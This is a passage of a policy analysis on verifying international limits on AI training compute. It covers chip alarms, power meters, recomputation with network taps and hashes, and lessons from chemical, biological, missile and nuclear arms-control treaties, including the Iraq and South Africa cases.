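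One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if every chip in a 10,000-chip cluster produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving unusually at the same time.

Kimpson's model also had only 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not adapted to evade the detector. The method depends heavily on the original recordings. Incomplete recordings may set off the alarm constantly, which inspectors would notice, but an operator who corrupts the recordings may keep the alarm silent during training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the alarm with work they know to be training.

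This kind of alarm means only that a chip did something undeclared. In the experiment, ordinary non-AI computing almost always set it off, and a weather center that tried a new simulation without declaring it probably would too. The method therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare every type of job. A strict presumption about undocumented compute might create such a requirement.

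#### Meters for a whole site

A single meter on a data center's power supply would be much simpler than a probe on every chip, which would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested such a meter on simulated power data. Their software detects the cycle of about a second that training produces in power use and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. When the simulated operator made no attempt to hide training, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

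Of eight ways to hide the cycle, only one worked well. In its strongest form it concealed training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87 percent of the runs. In small training experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent.

These figures are promising for such a cheap instrument, but nobody has yet confirmed them with measurements from a real multi-chip site. Other work with a similar cycle also sets off the detector. That could be a problem at a weather center, where the legitimate workload also advances in regular steps.

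Inspectors might instead use electricity to estimate how much computing took place, of whatever kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined this with Nvidia A100s, an older type of chip. The difficulty is that the energy an operation takes depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings, while the meter shows only the total. As long as the cluster has time to spare, the most hidden work that a power record cannot exclude is

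hidden operations = (uncertainty about the energy of declared work + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

In the worst case, this was 116 percent of what the chips could do at their declared precision, so the power record ruled out very little. The figure fell to 5.9 percent if inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions. If the weather cluster's H100s behaved like the A100s in the study, 5.9 percent of its 90-day maximum would be about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the MIRI draft's limit. Power records would be much more useful under a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

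### Recomputation

Instead of interpreting physical signals, a verifier can repeat some of the operator's work and see whether the results match. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes how rival states could do this:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. On an optical cable, a simple glass splitter can divert part of the light.
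2. The tap turns each stretch of data into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the data. It sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data and a list of the jobs it belongs to.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility inside the data center.
4. Computers in the facility check the data against the hashes, rerun the jobs and compare the results. They tell the verifier only what both sides have agreed to disclose.

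The hashes commit the operator to a record before it knows which parts the verifier will pick, so it can't make up a more favorable record later.

A small sample is enough to expose widespread lying. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

By this formula, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in a thousand, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note. The total number of records makes no difference. On the weather cluster, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 3.3 percent of a quarter's computing, so roughly 90 checks would give a 95 percent chance of detecting it. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, it would take about 920. (These two figures assume that each record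 covers the same amount of computing and that false ones always fail the check.)

The formula covers only jobs recorded under a false description. An operator could also leave a job out of the records. Compute accounting might reveal the missing time, and the taps might reveal unexplained data leaving the site.

#### Where to put the taps

The fingerprinting paper proposes a device for the links between a data center and the outside world. It would hash everything that passes through and remove hidden signals from the timing and addressing of the data. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors, because the operator could check every hash on its way to the verifier. The design is meant to scale to 100,000 chips or more and to withstand a government trying to cheat.

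A device in that position is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a hidden training run out of the building, but it cannot stop the run itself. The design assumes that the data center mainly answers requests from outside customers. A cluster that trains models for its owner exchanges most of its data internally, so inspectors would need either taps on the much faster internal links or a monitored boundary around the whole training cluster. Cankaya expects that internal taps would have to record random samples of the traffic, and it is not yet known whether this works at current network speeds.

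#### Getting the same answer twice

A rerun is useful only if honest work gives the same result both times. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Cankaya argues that operators can make exact reruns possible by recording the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how they divided the work among chips and how many requests they processed together. Of these, only the number of requests processed together changes constantly during inference.

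A mismatch may still come from a faulty chip or a software bug. Cankaya thinks the agreement would quickly collapse if verifiers treated every bug as a violation, but that cheating would become more attractive if operators could easily blame malfunctions. The working paper leaves future negotiators to decide how to tell malfunctions from cheating.

The verifier also has to trust the computer that reruns the job. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that reruns selected blocks of training or inference in a protected part of a processor. This could suit a company that pays a cloud provider to adapt a model and wants to check that the provider did so. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial processor, and proposes using at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. These must agree before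 any result leaves the facility.

Cryptography may eventually make these computers unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it, but producing the proof is still slow. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, an A100 took more than 13 minutes to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. The pass itself should take less than a second. Random sampling reduces the work because the operator has to prove only a few of its jobs.

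#### The first pilots

Both the working paper and the fingerprinting paper describe designs, so neither has a measured error rate. Cankaya presents the overall system as a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts.

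Two organizations began testing parts of such systems in 2026. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. Its recomputation method, DiFR, allows for small numerical differences between the original job and the rerun. (Amodo also hosted the H200 hardware for both experiments with current probes, so those results come from very similar equipment.)

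The startup Lucid Computing has installed monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. This is the more important test for a treaty because it will show how well the equipment withstands deliberate attacks. Amodo gives no results for either project.

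### Which purpose claims inspectors can check

How far inspectors can check a claim depends on what it says and on whether anyone was recording at the time.

| Purpose claim | Can inspectors check it? |
|---|---|
| "This cluster is too small or too poorly connected for a large training run." | Yes, now, by examining the hardware |
| "Our cloud customer is running inference." | Mostly, now, if the provider is independent of the customer |
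| "This program and these inputs produced this forecast." | Yes, now, by rerunning it, if the operator kept everything needed |
| "Our own cluster is running only inference." | Only with trusted sensors or taps, which are still experimental |
| "These jobs are all that the cluster did this quarter." | Only if the equipment was recording for the whole quarter |
| "Nobody trained a model on it last spring." | No, if nobody independent was recording then |
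| "We will use the model only in hospitals." | Not from the computing alone |

In the weather dispute, inspectors could still check much of the health ministry's account. If the ministry kept the original model, the hospital texts and its settings, the inspectors could rerun the whole project. In the earlier example with 8 billion parameters, that would take about a day and a half on 100 chips. If the rerun produced the same model, it would confirm that the ministry's data and settings produce that model. It would not show when the ministry did the work, since the government could have done it the night before the inspectors arrived, and it would leave nearly all of the three weeks' computing unexplained.

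Inspectors could have used hashes from the spring to confirm the date and sample the remaining jobs. The government can still offer invoices, staff testimony and its own logs, but a government willing to hide a training run could also fake them. Better classifiers will not solve this problem, because they need a recording to classify.

A use-based rule between rival states would therefore need a register of clusters, as the MIRI draft's training limits do, so that inspectors would know where to install the equipment. Presuming that undocumented compute was used for training would be fair only for periods after that equipment started working.

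## What earlier arms-control treaties required states to declare

Chemical plants, biology laboratories and missiles posed a similar problem before computing clusters did, because outsiders could not easily see what the facilities were making or what the missiles were carrying. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since 1997 and covers thousands of civilian plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check states' declarations.

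The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits chemicals according to their purpose. Under the OPCW's published definitions, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. States declare civilian plants on a different basis, because inspectors cannot examine the intentions of every chemical company. Tucker explains in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* that negotiators based routine checks on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that states had once made for military use. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, have almost no commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals are used commercially in small quantities, and Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

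### Plants declared for what they make

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* lists thresholds of 1 kilogram for the most closely controlled chemicals, 100 kilograms for certain others and 1 tonne for the rest. A state must declare a site if one of its plants produced, processed or consumed more than the threshold amount of a chemical in any of the past three years, or expects to next year. The threshold is 1 tonne for thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that can also be turned into mustard gas. A state must therefore declare a factory that uses 2 tonnes a year to make ink, but not one that uses 900 kilograms, even if the second factory has larger and more versatile equipment.

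The thresholds are higher for more common chemicals. States must declare a Schedule 3 plant once its output reaches 30 tonnes a year, according to FAS's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. They must also declare plants that make only unlisted organic chemicals if output is high enough, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*. The threshold for these plants is lower if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are elements common in chemical weapons.

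| Type of plant | Declaration starts above | Routine inspection starts above | Must the state declare capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne produced, processed or consumed | ten times the declaration threshold | yes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes produced | 200 tonnes | no |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes produced at a site | 200 tonnes | no |
| Unlisted, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical produced at a plant | 200 tonnes | no |
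| Former weapons plant | no minimum output | no minimum output | yes |

All the civilian triggers in the table are use-based, because they depend on what a plant has done or plans to do. Declarations for Schedule 2 plants must also state the plant's capacity and the purpose of each chemical. The treaty defines capacity as the amount of one specific chemical the plant could make in a year with the process it uses or plans to use. For a plant that can make many products, this figure shows how much more of the declared chemical it could produce, but not what else it could produce. Inspectors have to judge that on their first visit, when they assess how easily the site could be converted to making weapons.

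The rule for unlisted chemicals comes closest to a capability-based rule. It covers plants that make products such as fertilizer and pharmaceutical ingredients, which are not a concern in themselves. UK government (2016) guidance says these plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". Negotiators had no simple measure of versatility, so they used tonnage produced as a proxy. The proxy is rough because a versatile plant that stood idle all last year does not have to be on this year's list. Compute negotiators would not need such a proxy because chips have a standard measure of capacity, and the MIRI draft counts idle chips in full.

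The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the equipment used to make the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1. A state may hold at most 1 tonne of these chemicals for research, medicine or protection, and must make most of it at one small facility. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* gives the limits there as 100 liters for each reaction vessel and 500 liters for all the larger vessels combined. Inspectors can check the size of a vessel without knowing how it was used before they arrived. A compute agreement could exempt research in the same way, by limiting the number of chips at an approved laboratory and the speed of the connections between them.

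#### Late declarations and changes of plan

The convention also requires notice when a facility's use changes. If a company decides during the year to produce a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical above the threshold, its government must declare this at least five days before production begins. Declarations of past activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year. For 2024, 69 states with something to declare met the deadline and another 21 missed it, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Kuwait's declaration was due on March 31, 2025 and arrived on March 30, 2026.

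Declaring a chemical plant or installed chips late does limited harm, because they are usually still there when inspectors read the declaration. But a forbidden training run can finish within days, so a year-old declaration of use would be little help in stopping one.

Inspectors also give chemical plants more notice than would be safe for a data center. They announce a visit to a Schedule 2 site at least 48 hours ahead, and to a plant that makes unlisted chemicals at least 120 hours ahead. To hide forbidden production in those five days, a chemical company would have to clean its pipes, tanks and drains well enough to defeat laboratory tests. The operator of the weather cluster could use the same time to finish a forbidden run, copy the model elsewhere and delete the logs, which would leave no evidence of the run on the chips.

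This advantage of chemistry depends on inspectors taking samples, which they rarely did at industrial sites in the treaty's first decade. Tucker reports that several governments claimed, with no legal basis, that sampling at Schedule 2 plants was voluntary. To protect trade secrets, inspectors who took samples could set their software to identify only listed chemicals. A state that made an unlisted nerve agent could therefore have passed the test.

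### Plants declared for what they once did

The Chemical Weapons Convention still covers a weapons plant after it stops making weapons. Its definition of a production facility includes equipment designed, built or used since January 1, 1946 for the final stage of making chemical weapons or for filling them, and the buildings that house it. A factory that made nerve agent in 1960 and has made paint ever since must therefore be declared, unless its capacity was less than 1 tonne. By early 2007, 12 states had declared 65 production facilities.

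A state declaring a chemical weapons plant must give the plant's capacity, when it last produced weapons and what it has been used for since, according to the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. The owner then has to destroy the plant or get permission to convert it. Conversion means destroying all the specialized equipment and removing any special features of the buildings. The converted plant may never handle Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals. For ten years, inspectors may enter at any time, see everything and take samples anywhere, and the state must report on the plant each year.

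This history-based trigger could work well for some clusters. An agreement could keep any site that had trained a model above the limit on the register, whatever the site did afterward. If the government in the weather dispute said that a cluster now served hospitals, the cluster would still be subject to inspection. States would also only need reliable evidence that the large training run took place. The rule would not cover a cluster that had no such run in its past and switched to training later, so it could only supplement a capacity threshold.

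Conversion is harder to apply to compute clusters. A nerve agent plant has special ventilation and corrosion-resistant equipment that a paint factory does not need, so destroying that equipment does little harm to civilian production and makes a return to weapons slow. A weather forecast, a chatbot and a forbidden training run can all use the same chips. The closest equivalent to specialized equipment is the fast network between the chips, but weather simulations need that too. An owner who had to remove the network but kept the cables could also reinstall them far sooner than a chemical company could rebuild a reactor line.

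### Whether inspections reach the relevant plants

Under use-based triggers, the plants the OPCW watched most closely were often not those best able to make weapons. In November 2006, states had declared 5,225 plants for unlisted chemicals, more than five times as many as in the three schedules combined. Tucker reports that 10 to 15 percent of them, or roughly 520 to 780 plants, had flexible equipment that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Most Schedule 2 plants could not produce Schedule 1 chemicals at all. Yet in 2005 the OPCW spent about as many inspector-days on the few plants with listed chemicals (1,379) as on the thousands without (1,272).

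Governments disagreed about whether to inspect more of the unlisted plants. The OPCW's scientific advisers wanted more of these inspections and a better way of choosing the riskiest plants. Pakistan argued in 2003 that inspectors should not neglect dangerous chemicals in order to visit makers of relatively harmless ones. Many of the unlisted plants are in developing countries, which would have received more of the visits. A later review conference noted that directing inspections toward more relevant facilities was desirable, and the OPCW (2011) cited this when it introduced a new selection method.

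That method gives each plant a relevance score and sorts each country's uninspected plants by score into three pools. About 70 percent of inspections come from the pool that holds the most relevant third of each country's plants. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) found that high-scoring sites made up 22 percent of the sites open to inspection but received 40 percent of the inspections planned for 2022. Within a pool, however, the score made almost no difference. Low-scoring sites were 14 percent of the top pool and received 25 percent of its inspections, probably because the method also spreads visits among countries, and in a country with only a few simple plants, even the top third scores low.

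Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can receive no more than three inspections a year plus 5 percent of its declared sites in the Schedule 3 and unlisted categories, up to a maximum of 20. Any country with 340 or more such sites reaches that maximum, so one with 1,000 would have at most 2 percent of them inspected in a year. A similar formula for compute would protect the countries with the most chips from closer inspection. It would be safer to increase the number of inspections with a state's installed computing capacity.

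The lists have also been slow to include new agents. Soviet chemists developed the novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, but Schedule 1 still omitted them when Tucker wrote. Russia would not acknowledge them, and some Western governments feared that listing them would reveal how to make them. The parties added novichoks only in 2019, a year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. The ban had always covered them because it depends on purpose, but inspections did not. A list of declarable AI workloads would have the same weakness, and AI methods change faster than nerve agents do.

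### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspection system. From 1995 to 2001, about 55 states tried to negotiate one in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. Dando and Whitby (2025) recall that the system's measures were supposed to apply to all relevant facilities and activities while being as non-intrusive as possible.

The negotiators could not build the system around quantities of dangerous material. A microbe reproduces, so a laboratory with one vial on Monday can grow a large stock later. The chairman's compromise draft of 2001, known as the composite text, instead combined several kinds of trigger. Each year, states would have declared:

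- biodefense programs, which study how to protect people, animals or crops against biological attack;
- maximum-containment laboratories, built for the most dangerous pathogens, and some of the high-containment laboratories one level below;
- certain work with listed pathogens and toxins;
- certain production sites, such as vaccine plants.

A biodefense program is declarable because of its purpose, and work on a listed pathogen is declarable because of what the laboratory does. Containment is a capability-based trigger because it is a feature of the building. The production trigger combined use and capability, and delegations also discussed volume thresholds for fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. They never settled many of these details. One earlier draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group still had square brackets, which mark text that delegations had not agreed, around a proposal that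 states explain why their biodefense programs were acquiring equipment.

#### Why the United States rejected the text

On July 25, 2001, the US negotiator Donald Mahley told delegations that the United States could not support the draft Biological Weapons Protocol, even with changes. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) contains the most direct argument any government has made against a declaration system for dual-use facilities, and much of it concerns the criteria that trigger a declaration.

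Mahley first argued that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they opened, closed and moved too often for any list to stay accurate. Almost any biology site of reasonable size could switch to weapons work. Negotiators had copied the chemical convention, but the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognizable equipment. An undeclared plant of that kind would be suspicious, while an undeclared biology laboratory would not, because most laboratories would not have to be declared.

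The triggers would therefore have selected facilities almost at random, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those. Most visits would have gone to countries with large biotechnology industries, and Mahley thought these countries were the least likely to build weapons. The United States judged that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not have produced reliable evidence.

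Mahley also objected that declaring every biodefense activity would expose American vulnerabilities, while exempting some would let a cheating state hide violations among the exempt activities. Companies also had trade secrets to protect, including their overall production capacity, from which a competitor could estimate their market and profits. The owner of a large AI cluster could object to a public register for the same reason.

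#### The replies

Almost nobody else at the talks agreed with the United States. Pearson, Dando and Sims call the rejection an error in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (2002) and report that over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had just backed the composite text as the basis for a final decision. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, had warned that rejection would be a "stunning mistake". It argued that the draft's confidentiality rules protected the United States and that Washington had already won every point it considered critical. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Matt Robson, called the decision troubling in a statement reproduced in Scoop's *US biological weapons stand a serious setback* (2001).

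James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the original convention, told Congress that completing the protocol would improve US security despite its clear flaws. An official summary in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) quotes both his statement and Mahley's testimony. Mahley had judged the visits mainly by whether they would find a weapon. Supporters' main reply on substance was that declarations, visits and challenge investigations would work together. A government planning a secret program could not be sure of evading all of them, and might decide that the risk was too high.

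Both arguments have merit. Uncertainty can deter a government that has something to lose, but the effect is weak if inspectors would learn nothing at a site where a violation had occurred. The American decision may not have been the only obstacle, since some states still wanted export controls abolished in exchange for agreeing. No other verification system replaced the protocol.

#### Which side of the comparison clusters fall on

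Mahley's test was whether an undeclared facility would look suspicious. A government that failed to declare a cluster of 100,000 H100s would look suspicious, because such a cluster needs a huge building and about 100 megawatts of power, and few organizations can afford one. Seventeen H100s in an office are more like a biology laboratory, because there are many such sets, they move often and most of their owners are harmless. The declaration threshold therefore largely determines which precedent applies, and MIRI's own doubts about monitoring sets of 16 chips resemble Mahley's objection.

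Chips have to be manufactured, so states can check their registers against factory and sales records even when individual clusters are small. The Ad Hoc Group had no comparable way to check whether a list of laboratories was complete, because microbes can be grown.

A use-based trigger for compute would have the other weakness Mahley described. Most large clusters would legitimately be undeclared, so finding an undeclared cluster would not prove a violation.

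### Counting warheads on missiles

In their treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union had to choose whether to count warheads by capacity or by actual use. Satellite photographs show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, therefore attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, usually close to the most that the type had carried in flight tests. Each Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads and each American Minuteman III as three, even if some carried fewer.

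New START, which was in force between the United States and Russia from 2011 until February 2026, counted the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Bombers are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons, so an actual count would have been about zero.

| Weapon | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|
| One Minuteman III missile carrying one warhead | 3, unless the US had lowered the figure for the type | 1 |
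| Twenty Trident II missiles carrying four warheads each | 160 | 80 |
| One B-52 bomber able to carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles | 10 | 1 |

The United States declared 5,916 attributed warheads under START I in July 2009 and 1,800 warheads under New START in February 2011. Its deployed forces shrank only slightly between those dates, so most of the drop came from the new counting rules.

START I let a state lower the number of warheads attributed to a missile type, within limits. If the state removed more than two warheads per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one, so that it could not quickly put them back. This capacity figure was thus a presumption that a state could rebut by changing the hardware, but a log showing that the missile had carried fewer warheads the year before would not have been enough.

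#### How much the new count depended on inspection

START I already allowed each side up to ten inspections a year in which a missile was opened to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it. Covers hid the warheads' design. The two sides therefore had about 15 years of practice at counting covered warheads before they relied on the results.

New START asked for more precise information. At the start of an inspection at a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it for them to count. The host had to commit to a full list before knowing which entry the inspectors would check, as with the hashes that Cankaya proposes for computing. With ten such visits a year, a state that had secretly overloaded a tenth of its missiles would have had about a 65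 percent chance of being caught:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

When New START moved to actual warhead counts, inspectors had to verify an exact declaration about an individual missile at each inspection. This did not require more inspections, since the treaty allowed fewer in total than START I.

Two other episodes suggest that neither side could trust the other's count without this access. In 2002 the two governments signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side's operationally deployed warheads but contained no counting rules or inspections of its own. They never agreed on exactly what the limit covered. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume. Its last declared total, in September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Satellites could still detect the missiles, but the treaty no longer counted them by type. In its compliance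 report for that year, the US State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout.

#### What carries over to chips

An attribution rule for compute would count each cluster as if it had trained models all quarter. This would be harsh if the training limit were low. Under the MIRI draft's limit, anyone who owned more than about 325 H100s would exceed it every quarter, even if they ran only weather forecasts. Overcounting was workable under START I because its ceiling of 6,000 warheads left room for large forces. Attribution would suit an agreement that capped each country's total computing capacity much better than one that banned individual training runs.

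New START's counts of actual warheads are harder to adapt to compute clusters, because the treaty limited a stock, while a training limit applies to a total that builds up over time. An inspector who finds four warheads on a missile has the number the treaty needs, but one who finds a cluster forecasting the weather learns nothing about the 10^24 FLOP it may have performed last week. Loading warheads also takes a trained crew and heavy equipment, and the host had to stop moving missiles soon after inspectors named the base they would visit, whereas an operator can change a cluster's workload remotely in minutes. Counting a cluster's actual use would therefore require continuous recording, rather than the ten visits a year that New START needed.

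Bomber loads could change too quickly to be worth counting, so negotiators agreed on a nominal figure for each bomber, which for a B-52 could be a twentieth of the actual load. Both sides accepted this because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poor weapons for a surprise attack. A similar discount for clusters whose owners say they only run inference would be much riskier, because a secret training run gives no such warning.

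## What happened when inspected states had to prove their innocence

Under the treaties on chemical weapons and missiles, a state's declaration generally stood unless inspectors found something wrong with it. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council instead required Iraq to show that it no longer had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. In the same year, South Africa invited inspectors to check that it had declared all its enriched uranium. Both countries' accounts had gaps. Inspectors resolved the most important South African gap within two years, but some of Iraq's were still unresolved in 2003 and helped to justify an invasion.

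### Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons

Security Council Resolution 687, of April 3, 1991, required Iraq to let international inspectors supervise the destruction of its banned weapons. Iraq declared part of its chemical and missile arsenal, denied having any biological or nuclear weapons program, and kept some weapons back. In July 1991 Hussein Kamal, who ran the country's arms industry, ordered the destruction of the weapons it had kept back. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by UNMOVIC, then the UN inspectorate, reports that Iraq said it had destroyed missiles, bulk chemical and biological agents, and bombs and warheads filled with them. Iraq said it did so because they would "complicate matters and prolong the process".

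The destruction had the opposite effect. No inspector was present, and Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the documents. The first UN inspectorate, UNSCOM, spent years trying to work out how much agent Iraqi staff had destroyed that summer, and when.

Iraq was also hiding a biological weapons program. Within two years, it had built its main plant, Al Hakam, and produced more than 27,000 liters of agent there. It then converted the plant to look like a civilian factory. UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrient medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents on a large scale but still denied making weapons. After Kamal defected to Jordan in August, Iraq handed over boxes of weapons records that it said had been on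 his chicken farm.

In this case a gap in the accounts helped expose a violation. Inspectors had import figures from outside Iraq, and hospital use could not plausibly explain such large purchases. But the episode also gave governments good reason to distrust Iraq's later declarations.

### The quantities "unaccounted for" in 2003

UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq ended in December 1998. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of the banned programs was gone but that important questions remained. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and required a full declaration within 30 days. Inspectors returned that month under UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, which listed about 100 unresolved issues.

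One of the largest gaps in Iraq's weapons declarations came from two conflicting Iraqi accounts. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document listed only 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said it had produced about 8,500 liters of anthrax and destroyed all of it in 1991. It had no convincing evidence of this, and inspectors suspected it had made more.

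Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on January 27, 2003, that Iraqi officials argued they should be presumed innocent without evidence against them. In the statement, which The Independent reproduced, Blix replied that UNMOVIC was presuming neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none, and that "presumptions do not solve the problem." In February, he warned the Council in *Report by Hans Blix* not to conclude too quickly that the 1,000 tonnes existed, though he said they might.

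UNMOVIC was less neutral in its working paper of March 6, writing that the onus was "clearly on Iraq" to give inspectors confidence in its declarations, and that there was a strong presumption that about 10,000 liters of anthrax had survived. On March 18 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, listed for Parliament what inspectors had left unaccounted for, including the 10,000 liters and up to 6,500 chemical munitions. He called the idea that Saddam Hussein had unilaterally destroyed the weapons "palpably absurd". The invasion began two days later. The US government also justified the war by saying that Iraq had banned weapons, RFE/RL reported.

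By then UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The inspectors found no sign of banned chemical or biological work since 1998. They established that one declared missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers, and Iraq began destroying its stock on March 1. But the inspections did not shorten the list of unresolved issues, because most concerned events more than a decade old. Iraq had only just begun to make up for the missing records. In early March it promised to propose a way to measure how much VX nerve agent and anthrax it had destroyed (UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003)), and Britain's Iraq Inquiry describes an Iraqi excavation meant to establish the quantities.

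The claim Blair had called absurd was largely true. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the war, judged in its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found a small number of old chemical munitions but no credible sign that production had resumed.

#### What concealment and missing records each contributed

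Few governments believed Iraq because it had a record of concealment. It had lied about an entire weapons program for four years, and in 2003 it was still giving incomplete answers. It named fewer than 132 specialists who had worked on chemical weapons, while UNMOVIC knew of more than 325 at a single establishment. According to Survey Group findings quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Saddam Hussein also hoped to preserve the ability to rebuild the weapons once sanctions ended.

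Iraq could not clear itself even when it was telling the truth, because the records were missing and some of the people who knew what had happened were afraid to say so. Scientists from the biological program later told investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had hidden this from the UN because they feared his reaction.

Iraq had therefore violated its duty to account for its weapons, but it no longer had the stockpiles. Presuming that it still had them led to the wrong verdict in 2003. An agreement that treated missing records as a procedural violation would have prevented this mistake.

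### How nuclear inspectors treat a gap

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, expects gaps. For each accounting period, inspectors calculate a plant's "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + material received) − (material shipped + closing stock)

The result is rarely zero, even when nobody has taken any material. Scales and laboratory tests are slightly inaccurate, and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors therefore estimate how large a gap could come from measurement error alone. If the standard deviation of that error is 5 kilograms, a gap of 4 kilograms is unremarkable. If the gap is 20 kilograms, inspectors need to investigate, and they may find a faulty scale, a clerical mistake, a blocked pipe or a theft.

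The size of the gap does not show which of these it was. If inspectors investigate whenever the gap is more than two standard deviations from zero, about one balance in 20 will trigger an investigation by chance even when nothing has been diverted. A small gap does not prove innocence either, because at a plant with poor measurements, someone could remove enough material for a bomb without the gap exceeding normal measurement error.

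*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes that AI developers or data-center operators submit hardware inventories, much as nuclear plants send the IAEA itemized lists of their material. Inspectors can check a list of chips by counting them, so the errors would lie mainly in the records of how the chips were used.

### How South Africa closed its gap

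South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and began a seventh. It dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10, 1991. The treaty did not require it to reveal the former program, and at first it didn't. In October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium. IAEA member states had asked the agency to check that the list was complete.

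Inspectors soon found an apparent discrepancy at the pilot enrichment plant, which had made the weapons material (IAEA, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities*, 1992). An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, about 0.7 percent of which is the isotope uranium-235, and produces a small amount of uranium rich in that isotope and a much larger amount of depleted uranium. The uranium-235 in the two outputs should add up to the amount that went in. The South Africans had measured the enriched product carefully, but not the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless.

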